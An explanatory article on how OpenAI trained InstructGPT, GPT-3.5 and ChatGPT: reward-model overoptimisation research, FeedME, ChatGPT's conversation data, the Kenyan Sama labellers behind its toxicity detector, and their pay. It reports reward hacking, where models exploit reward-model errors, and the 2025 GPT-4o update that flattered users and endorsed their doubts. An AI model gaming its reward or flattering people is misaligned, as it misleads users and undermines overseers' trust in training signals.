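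Training with human feedback took under 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore conclude that, at least for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more value from further training of this kind than from a larger model. The percentage does not include what OpenAI paid the labellers.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

The language model learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly, and the reward model makes mistakes. If it overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. When training goes too far, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Stiennon's team saw this in 2020, when their model's summaries got worse after they trained it too hard against their reward model.

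*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example of a model with three possible answers to a prompt. The model gives two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time each and an odd one 2 percent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent some irrelevant feature. If only the odd answer has this feature, and has it in full, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

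With a KL penalty and no other terms, the best strategy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows the outcome for a strong and a weak penalty.

| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of odd answers | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

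With the stronger penalty, training mostly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, and quality improves. With the weaker penalty, it shifts to the odd answer, and quality falls sharply. Someone who watched only the reward would see steady progress. The rewards are on an invented scale, so although the last column uses the same coefficient as OpenAI, it doesn't show what happened to InstructGPT. Real training also usually stops short of the best possible strategy.

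Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using OpenAI's InstructGPT set-up. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the larger model's score rose at first and later fell.

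They described these curves with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the model it started from. One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward, which leaves the language model unchanged. The improvement in true score is then d(a − bd), where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(a − b log d), which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more slowly. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than chance.

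Gao and colleagues also found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the model's true score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. The finding can still be consistent with the poor ratings that OpenAI's labellers gave to models trained without a penalty, because over a fixed number of training steps such a model may drift past the point where its true score peaks.

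One might expect to solve the problem by collecting many more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, suggest that this helps only slowly. They consider a simplified problem in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and show that the average improvement can be no greater than

s √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

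K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The "min" means that the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Even good data can't improve a model much if the model may not drift far, and allowing more drift doesn't help it pick out good answers that the comparisons don't cover. The logarithm appears because the comparisons help find the best of a limited number of answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of a few. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 11 percent.

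Their experiments broadly fit this pattern. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99 percent of the variation in the best improvement achieved, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M itself fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, which is relevant because human labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. However, Aouad and colleagues only chose among answers that a model had already written. They have not yet tested the result with human judgments or by retraining a language model.

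Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, to train the reward model on the kind of answers it will have to score. Ouyang and colleagues note that the second and third stages can be repeated like this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of labellers. Overoptimisation decreased, most when they trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

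The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods' results, with GPT-4 as the judge. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes.

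*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training and finds that some make almost no difference and others even help. For example, a reward model might give a badly wrong score to an answer that the language model almost never writes, and the error would matter only if training made that answer more common. The share of labellers' choices that a reward model predicts correctly, about 72 percent in OpenAI's test, therefore only partly indicates how well it will work in training. A single consistent error can matter more than many scattered ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which led to overoptimisation.

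These experiments mostly measure how poorly a reward model predicts its judge's preferences, and are designed as if the judge were correct. But human judges can be wrong. If labellers tend to prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will reward the falsehood, and training it on more comparisons from the same people will reinforce the error.

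Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later.

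## How did GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT come out of this process?

The InstructGPT models that Ouyang and colleagues tested were research models. The versions that OpenAI's customers used for most of 2022 had learned from the same labellers, but by a simpler method without reinforcement learning. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model trained with reinforcement learning, on 28 November 2022 and ChatGPT two days later.

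### The models behind the names

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and made it the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software sends prompts to OpenAI's models. Most of the announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), is about reinforcement learning. But OpenAI said in a footnote that customers were getting updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method". It promised to describe this method in a later publication.

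The footnote was easy to miss, and many researchers outside OpenAI assumed that text-davinci-002, the next model in this line, had gone through reinforcement learning. Some blamed that training for the model's tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly. OpenAI cleared this up only in late 2022, on a short web page called *Model index for researchers*. The same page made the name GPT-3.5 public, so until then customers had been using text-davinci-002 without knowing that it was no longer a version of GPT-3.

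GPT-3.5 is a series of models. When ChatGPT came out, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI defined the series as models trained on a blend of text and computer code from before the last quarter of 2021. According to *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), text-davinci-002 came from code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 built on text-davinci-002. The table also includes the last GPT-3 model in the line and ChatGPT.

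| Model | Released | Built on | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | By January 2022 | GPT-3 | Imitation of demonstrations and top-rated outputs (FeedME) |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | New training on text and code | None; a base model |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-002 | Comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning |
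| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI did not name | Written conversations, rankings of replies and reinforcement learning |

The common statement that OpenAI made GPT-3.5 with RLHF is therefore true of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, but not of the two earlier models in the series. Labellers' judgments did shape text-davinci-002, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

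"Built on" is also a loose description of text-davinci-003. OpenAI presented it as an improvement on text-davinci-002, which could mean that training started from the older model's parameters or only that OpenAI had refined its training method.

The new base model, code-davinci-002, complicates comparisons between GPT-3 and its successors. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 reflected different opinions from the original GPT-3. Human feedback is one possible reason, but text-davinci-003 also descended from a base model that was trained on different text and a lot of code. A fair test of the feedback's effect would compare text-davinci-003 with code-davinci-002.

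### Imitating only the best answers

OpenAI called its simpler method FeedME. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the definition from OpenAI's index, which describes FeedME as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

FeedME used the 1-to-7 scores, which OpenAI had not used to train the InstructGPT reward model. OpenAI said it had trained the deployed models on the same feedback, so some of the top-rated outputs probably came from the InstructGPT labelling sessions.

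If labellers score five answers to one prompt 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, FeedME adds the first to the demonstrations and discards the rest. The model then learns to predict that answer, just as it would if a person had written it. It doesn't learn that the second answer was nearly as good or that the last was terrible. A ranking of the same five answers would give a reward model ten pairs to learn from, and reinforcement learning would then make badly scored answers less likely as well as good ones more likely.

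A little arithmetic shows how far this kind of filtering can move a model. If q(x, y) is the chance that a labeller gives answer y to prompt x a 7, then a model that perfectly imitated the surviving answers would produce y with probability

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × q(x, y) / Q(x)

Here p_old is the probability under the model that wrote the answers, and Q(x) is the average of q over all of that model's answers to the prompt. Suppose the model gives clear answers half the time and rambling ones the other half, and labellers give 40 percent of the clear answers and 10 percent of the rambling ones a score of 7. Of every 100 answers, 20 clear ones and 5 rambling ones remain, so the new model gives clear answers 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI repeated the process with answers from the new model, the figure would rise to 94 percent.

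One round of filtering in this example multiplies the ratio of clear to rambling answers by four. Reinforcement learning can raise the ratio much more. If the reward model scored clear answers just 0.1 higher, the best strategy would multiply the ratio by about 150, assuming the penalty coefficient of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and no other terms in the objective. Training usually stops well short of that, but the difference helps explain why overoptimisation is mainly a worry with reinforcement learning. Under FeedME, a person has read and approved every model output in the training set, and there is no reward model whose mistakes the language model could learn to exploit. Labellers can still approve bad answers by mistake, for example by giving a 7 to a fluent answer with a false date.

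The method also depends on labellers using the scale in the same way. A labeller who gives many 7s adds more model outputs to the training set than a stricter one, whereas a labeller's generosity doesn't affect a ranking.

Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the January announcement, later said that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had gone through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have acquired the resulting behaviour by imitating their outputs.

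### The return to reinforcement learning

For text-davinci-003, OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons and used PPO, the algorithm used in the InstructGPT paper. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, a news article on the release, quotes Leike saying the model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. This agrees with OpenAI's view in January that its training mostly "unlocks" abilities that a model already has but users struggle to bring out with prompts.

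Scale AI was one of the firms that had supplied the InstructGPT labellers. Its *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the new model with text-davinci-002. One task was to classify 250 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model did slightly better, classifying 91.6 percent correctly against the new model's 87.2 percent, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the new model's accuracy was more than 30 percent higher than the older one's, and about equal to the older model's accuracy with examples. The new model was also much better at writing rhyming poems.

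The new model also wrote more. Scale AI asked both models to summarise the introductions of 60 Wikipedia articles, and text-davinci-003's summaries were about 65 percent longer. Asked for a single sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with the older model's 23. The Decoder gives an example in which a user asks which software frameworks could support a web application and what their pros and cons are. The older model named three and said each had pros and cons, while the new one produced a numbered list and described those pros and cons.

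Scale AI was not a neutral judge, since it had provided human feedback for the new model and sells such work. The results also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI cautioned in its index that it generally used the best data available when training each model, so text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as a different method.

### Teaching a model to hold a conversation

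InstructGPT had learned mostly from single requests. Chat made up only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts in the comparison data, according to Ouyang and colleagues. A chatbot has to handle follow-up questions, such as "can you make it shorter?", that make no sense without the earlier messages.

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. For the supervised stage, people it called AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see replies suggested by a model while writing their own. This presumably saved time, but it may also have drawn the trainers towards the model's existing phrasing and opinions. Because the trainers invented the user's side, the conversations reflected what they thought people would ask a chatbot, at a time when few people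 had used one like ChatGPT.

OpenAI mixed the new conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. OpenAI did not describe the conversion, but the obvious way is to treat each prompt as a user's message and the labeller's answer as the assistant's reply. The demonstrations that the Upwork and Scale AI contractors had written for InstructGPT thus became part of ChatGPT's training, which is the clearest documented link between those 40 or so people and the chatbot.

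OpenAI also changed how it collected comparisons. It took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random from each, and generated several alternatives for trainers to rank. Trainers could now judge whether a reply fitted the earlier conversation, for example whether it answered a follow-up question or repeated an earlier point. But they still ranked one message at a time, so they did not directly judge how a whole conversation had gone.

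OpenAI used these rankings to train reward models, fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO, and went through the process several times. Trainers could therefore rank replies from newer versions of the chatbot, which should have helped limit overoptimisation.

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company attributed this to overoptimisation and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Scale AI's measurements of text-davinci-003 fit this explanation, though OpenAI offered it only for ChatGPT.

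To show what had improved, OpenAI asked InstructGPT and ChatGPT to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then imagined, as a game, what he would make of the modern country. The instructions for evaluating InstructGPT already covered correcting false premises, so the aim was not new. OpenAI also chose the example itself. The two models differed in both their base model and their feedback, so it is impossible to tell which explains the different answers.

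OpenAI did not say which GPT-3.5 model it built ChatGPT from, only that the model had finished training in early 2022. That date fits code-davinci-002 or text-davinci-002 better than text-davinci-003, which came out two days before ChatGPT. It is therefore more likely that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were both built from an earlier model than that ChatGPT was built from text-davinci-003.

### What OpenAI left out

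OpenAI published much less about the people who trained ChatGPT than about those who trained InstructGPT. The table compares the InstructGPT paper with the post that introduced ChatGPT.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 40 | Not stated |
| Suppliers | Upwork and Scale AI | Not stated |
| Instructions | Published in part | Not included |
| Amount of data | Number of prompts at each stage | Not stated |
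| Mix of requests | Percentages for ten categories | Not stated |
| Agreement between labellers | About 73 percent | Not stated |

OpenAI named its computing supplier, Microsoft's Azure service. The acknowledgements in its ChatGPT post list dozens of contributors but don't identify any of them as trainers. Scale AI has said it supplied feedback for text-davinci-003, which makes it a plausible supplier for ChatGPT too but doesn't establish that it was one. Readers also can't work out from the post how many of the trainers' conversations were about medicine or law, or were in a language other than English.

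Some of the instructions became public later. In February 2023, after users had complained about answers they considered politically biased or offensive, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) to clarify how it shaped ChatGPT's behaviour. It also released a *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers requests for inappropriate content and "culture war" topics, among other things. The snapshot shows the guidelines at one point in a process that kept changing.

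The Model Spec sets out OpenAI's rules more fully. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended researchers and AI trainers to use the document as guidelines for reinforcement learning from human feedback. That makes it the nearest public equivalent to the instructions the InstructGPT labellers received. But the *Model Spec* (2025) warns that the public version "may not include every detail" and that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully follow it. It describes what OpenAI wants from its models, but not who ranked the answers or how often those people followed the rules.

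OpenAI partly described its later methods in its 2025 explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update. It still started with a base model and supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses. Elsewhere in the industry, training methods have changed a great deal since ChatGPT. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning in 2022 and 2023. By 2024, developers of openly documented models were adding reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, while companies that kept their methods private used many stages of human feedback. In 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, and some developers now train many specialist models. Lambert and Timbers think these methods changed more in the past year than in the three before it.

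## What did the workers in Kenya label, and how were the labels used?

Workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, a San Francisco firm, started labelling text for ChatGPT's content detector in November 2021, a year before the chatbot came out, and delivered their last batch in March 2022. The most detailed account is Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, which drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

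### Three teams and a difficult case

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split about three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. The workers read and labelled tens of thousands of passages from OpenAI, and more senior labellers checked the results. The Wall Street Journal podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the labels had subcategories, so workers on the sexual content team, for example, had to record whether a passage described incest.

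Later reports give a larger workforce. The Wall Street Journal puts it at about 50, and The Guardian gives 51, a figure from former workers who petitioned the Kenyan parliament. Accounts of a day's work vary even more. Sama put it at 70 passages, while a worker interviewed in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023) put it at as many as 700. One reason may be that the passages grew longer, from no more than two sentences at first to five or six paragraphs later.

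In early March 2022 one Sama employee was unsure how to label an explicit story. One character clearly did not consent at the beginning but later seemed to take part willingly. According to documents that Perrigo saw, the employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether this counted as sexual violence. The documents record no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The case is hard because a single label applies to the whole passage, but the situation in the passage changes partway through. OpenAI could have settled it with a rule, such as that an assault anywhere in the text determines the label. Without a rule, two careful labellers could choose different labels, and the detector would learn from contradictory examples.

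In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, which was apparently unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered 1,400 images, some of which were classed in a billing document as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI added instructions covering illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama then ended the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its OpenAI projects. OpenAI said it had never wanted child abuse images and blamed a miscommunication. It said it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what they contained.

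### Labels for a detector, not rankings for a chatbot

OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. The company said their work had also helped remove toxic material from the training data of tools like ChatGPT. This filtering probably mattered more for later models than for the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI built from a model that finished training in early 2022, when Sama was still delivering labels or had only just stopped.

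In an interview, *The Human Cost of AI*, Mophat Okinyi, one of the workers, describes the job as classifying more than 700 texts a day. TIME's report does not say that these workers ranked ChatGPT's answers, and their work ended eight months before ChatGPT was released.

Press coverage often blurs the distinction between training the filter and training the language model. CMSWire's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* does so in its headline, and a later article in TIME says the workers classified toxic material "to train ChatGPT to avoid parroting it". Such wording is fair if "ChatGPT" means the whole product, including its filter, but it suggests that the labels directly taught the language model how to answer. PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave* more accurately explains that the labelled samples went into "another AI", which learned to spot and remove similar text.

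OpenAI has never said who ranked answers for ChatGPT, so some of those people could have been in Kenya too. But the accounts of Sama's OpenAI teams describe only classification, not comparisons between answers.

### Who wrote the passages?

The workers did not know where the passages came from. Perrigo traced the story in the consent case to an erotica website, so people had written at least some of the material. The Wall Street Journal, citing an OpenAI research paper, reported that AI systems had generated other passages and that OpenAI's researchers reviewed texts before sending them to Sama.

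The paper is presumably *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a detector that OpenAI built in the same period. The researchers had too few real examples of some categories, including self-harm and graphic violence, so they used GPT-3 to write more. One prompt asked for an online forum post with some writing errors, and specified the topic, the narrator, the time and a word to include. The researchers varied these details at random so that the passages would differ.

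This makes it difficult to judge a passage's origin from its style. Samples that The Guardian read appeared to come from chat forums and included descriptions of suicide attempts, but GPT-3 could have written something similar on request. The workers very probably read a mixture of human and machine-written text, in unknown proportions. Even when GPT-3 had written a passage, their task was to assign it to a category, not to judge whether it was a good answer to a question.

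Markov and colleagues do not name Sama. They mention "data vendors" in the plural, so other firms may also have supplied labels. Their paper is the best guide to how OpenAI used such labels because its dates and subjects closely match those of the Kenyan project, but the detector it describes may not be exactly the one used in ChatGPT.

### From categories to scores

The detector gives each passage a score for each of the eight categories in the table. The last three categories are severe forms of sexual, hateful and violent content. The percentages show how often each category appeared among passages the researchers took from customer traffic, either at random or by a more selective method called active learning.

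| Category | What it covers | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Explicit or implied sexual behaviour | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Hate | Abuse of a group or its members because of their identity | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Violence | Depictions of, threats of or support for physical violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Harassment | Text that could torment or annoy real people | 0.55% | 6.41% |
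| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Sexual, minors | Sexual content involving children | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hate, threatening | Hateful text that threatens or calls for violence | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence, graphic | Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |

The scheme also lists acceptable material that resembles these categories, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to criticise it. A warning that people who threaten immigrants will go to jail contains most of the same words as a threat, so a detector must be trained on examples of both to tell them apart.

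Under this scheme, the answer to the Sama employee's question might not have mattered much, because erotica and depictions of illegal sexual acts both count as undesired sexual content and neither subcategory has its own score. The answer could still have affected the violence label. Sama's teams may also have used a different list of subcategories, since the published scheme has none for incest.

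Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and added examples to the labelling instructions. They also audited the labels, but found that measuring how often a labeller agreed with an auditor, the usual method, was almost useless for rare categories. A labeller who never marked anything as a hateful threat would be right 99.97 percent of the time on random traffic. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten passages that labellers had marked and ten that the detector had scored as more than 50 percent likely to belong. They found wrong labels among the marked passages, and cases that labellers had missed among the high-scoring ones.

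To find further mistakes, the researchers split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They audited some of the passages on which the model and the labeller disagreed. If more than 30 percent of the labels they checked were wrong, labellers relabelled all the disputed passages.

The detector started as a small GPT model that had already learned to predict text. As with the InstructGPT reward model, OpenAI replaced its last layer, this time with eight small networks that each produce one score between 0 and 1. For a single category, a standard loss for this kind of yes-or-no prediction is

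loss = −[t log s(x) + (1 − t) log(1 − s(x))]

Here s(x) is the detector's score for passage x, and t is 1 if the labeller put the passage in the category and 0 if not. If the detector gives a passage a violence score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the labeller marked it as violent and 2.30 if not. As with the reward model, training corrects confident mistakes the most.

### Finding rare examples

A detector needs many examples of what it should catch, but almost 97 percent of randomly chosen customer traffic was harmless. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which an early version of the detector is used to choose the passages people label next. OpenAI combined a random sample, passages that the detector scored highly, and passages with scores near 0.5, where the detector was least certain.

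In one experiment, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples. They trained a detector, used it to score 500,000 passages of customer traffic, chose about 2,000 for people to label, added these to the training data and repeated the process. About 40 percent of the passages chosen this way belonged to at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4 percent of those chosen at random. A random batch of 2,000 would contain less than one hateful threat on average, whereas this method, called active learning, found about 13.

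This saves labelling time but makes the work more unpleasant. A labeller would find about one undesired passage in every 30 from random traffic, but one in every two or three among the selected passages. If OpenAI chose passages for Sama this way, that would partly explain why the workers found them so disturbing.

### Where to set the threshold

A developer has to choose the score above which to flag or block a passage. A low threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more harmless text.

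Suppose a detector checks 100,000 passages, of which 480 are violent. OpenAI found this proportion in its random sample, but the other numbers in the table are invented.

| Threshold | Violent passages caught | Violent passages missed | Harmless passages blocked | Share of blocked passages that are violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 150 | 330 | 10 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 180 | 90 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 390 | 90 | 300 | 57% |

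Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 90 more violent passages but wrongly blocks 210 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If they are equally bad, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds, with 270 mistakes in total. If missing a violent passage is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, 0.2 is best, with a weighted total of 660 (4 × 90 + 300) compared with 810 at 0.5.

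Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and a miss is c times as bad as a wrongful block. For a passage with score s, the expected harm is s × c if it is let through and 1 − s if it is blocked. These are equal when s = 1/(1 + c), so the developer should block anything above that score. The threshold is 0.5 when c is 1 and 0.2 when c is 4. An app for schoolchildren might therefore use a lower threshold than a tool for crime novelists, even with the same detector.

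### How accurate was it?

Precision and recall describe a detector's performance at a single threshold. Precision is the share of flagged passages that belong to the category, and recall is the share of passages in the category that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.5 in the example, precision is 77 percent and recall is 62.5 percent (300 out of 480). Markov and colleagues summarise performance over all thresholds with the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about equal to the category's share of the test text.

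On public text that OpenAI had labelled, the detector scored 0.97 for sexual content but only 0.61 for graphic violence and 0.62 for harassment. On that text it did better than Perspective, a comment-moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, in the categories that could be compared, but Perspective did better in most categories on Jigsaw's own collection of comments. A detector's results depend heavily on whether the people who labelled the test text used the same definitions as those who labelled its training data.

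Labelled customer traffic greatly improved the detector. The researchers first trained it on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 artificial ones and finally 60,000 labelled passages from customers. When they tested it on other customer traffic, its AUPRC rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and then to 0.62 for self-harm, and from 0.42 to 0.55 and then to 0.84 for hate. Public and artificial examples were evidently a poor substitute for having people label the kind of text the detector would have to judge. The paper doesn't say which workers labelled the customer passages.

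Training on labelled text can also teach a detector to flag harmless words. An early version confidently classified the words "black women" as hateful, probably because such terms often appear in abusive text. To correct this, the researchers made pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. The pairs were meant to teach the detector that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. This reduced the problem, but the word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could raise the sexual score.

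### Blocking text and changing the model

| | Detector labels | RLHF rankings |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker reads | One passage | Several answers to the same prompt |
| What the worker decides | Which listed categories it belongs to | Which answer is better |
| What OpenAI trains on the judgments | A separate classifier | A reward model, used to train the language model |
| Effect | The software can flag or block text | The language model tends to write different text |

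Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. Training on rankings can make the chatbot more likely to decline or to offer a firm but polite letter instead. A detector can only flag a threat the chatbot has already written, so that the software can withhold it. The chatbot is just as likely to write the threat next time. The two methods are easy to confuse because the user doesn't see a threatening letter in either case.

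A reward model's score can show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. A detector's score estimates how likely a passage is to belong to a category, so a developer can set a threshold for it.

The Kenyan labels may also have affected what OpenAI's later models tended to write, by being used to filter training data. This effect would not have involved any worker judging the models' answers to users' requests.

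A detector also finds only the categories of content it was built to find. The 2022 scheme had no category for advice on committing crimes, so InstructGPT's paragraph on shoplifting would probably have passed. Its false story about Columbus would probably have passed too, because it contains nothing sexual, hateful or violent.

### What OpenAI's moderation models cover now

OpenAI's current general moderation model dates from September 2024. It is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Its 13 categories now separate stated intention to self-harm from instructions for doing so, and threatening harassment from other harassment. Two new categories cover advice on violent and non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". There is still no category for false statements.

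The model can check images for violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, but it checks only text for hate, harassment, advice on wrongdoing and sexual content involving minors. It does not check audio. OpenAI provides a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, but only to approved organisations.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) includes a table comparing AUPRC results on public text with those that Markov's team reported in 2022. The comparison is approximate because some definitions have changed.

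| Category | 2022 detector | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Hate | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The largest gains were in harassment and graphic violence, the weakest categories in 2022, while the results for hate hardly changed. The newer model also handles more languages. Only about 5 percent of the 2022 training examples were not in English. OpenAI ran an internal test in 40 languages and found that the 2024 model did better than its immediate predecessor in nearly all of them.

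OpenAI says the newer scores are closer to true probabilities, which makes thresholds easier to choose. But in its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. It notes that the detector can flag even a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful thing the user asked for.

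## How were outsourced labellers paid and treated, and what followed?

Most of the Sama employees who labelled text for OpenAI's content detector took home less than $1.50 an hour, according to Perrigo, whose TIME investigation drew partly on workers' payslips. Sama disputed several of his findings.

| | Perrigo's account | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior labellers, up to $2 for senior ones | $1.46 to $3.74 |
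| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home | The $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some workers only in groups | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

### Pay and workload

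A junior labeller's basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. Sama added a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and paid commission for accuracy and speed. A labeller who exceeded every target took home $1.44 an hour, only 9 percent more than the usual minimum of $1.32.

For these junior workers, the lowest wage Sama reported is two cents above the highest Perrigo found, a difference the exchange rate could explain. The larger disagreement is over who earned as much as $3.74. Sama declined to say which jobs paid that much, so Perrigo's figures are better evidence of what most of the team earned.

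Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Junior labellers took home less than that, though the real gap is smaller if the minimum is a wage before tax. In a separate dispute with Facebook moderators, Sama defended its pay by saying it offered four times the local minimum wage, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Four times the receptionist's minimum would be about $6 an hour, well above anything Sama claimed to pay on the OpenAI project, so it must have used a lower minimum or been describing different jobs.

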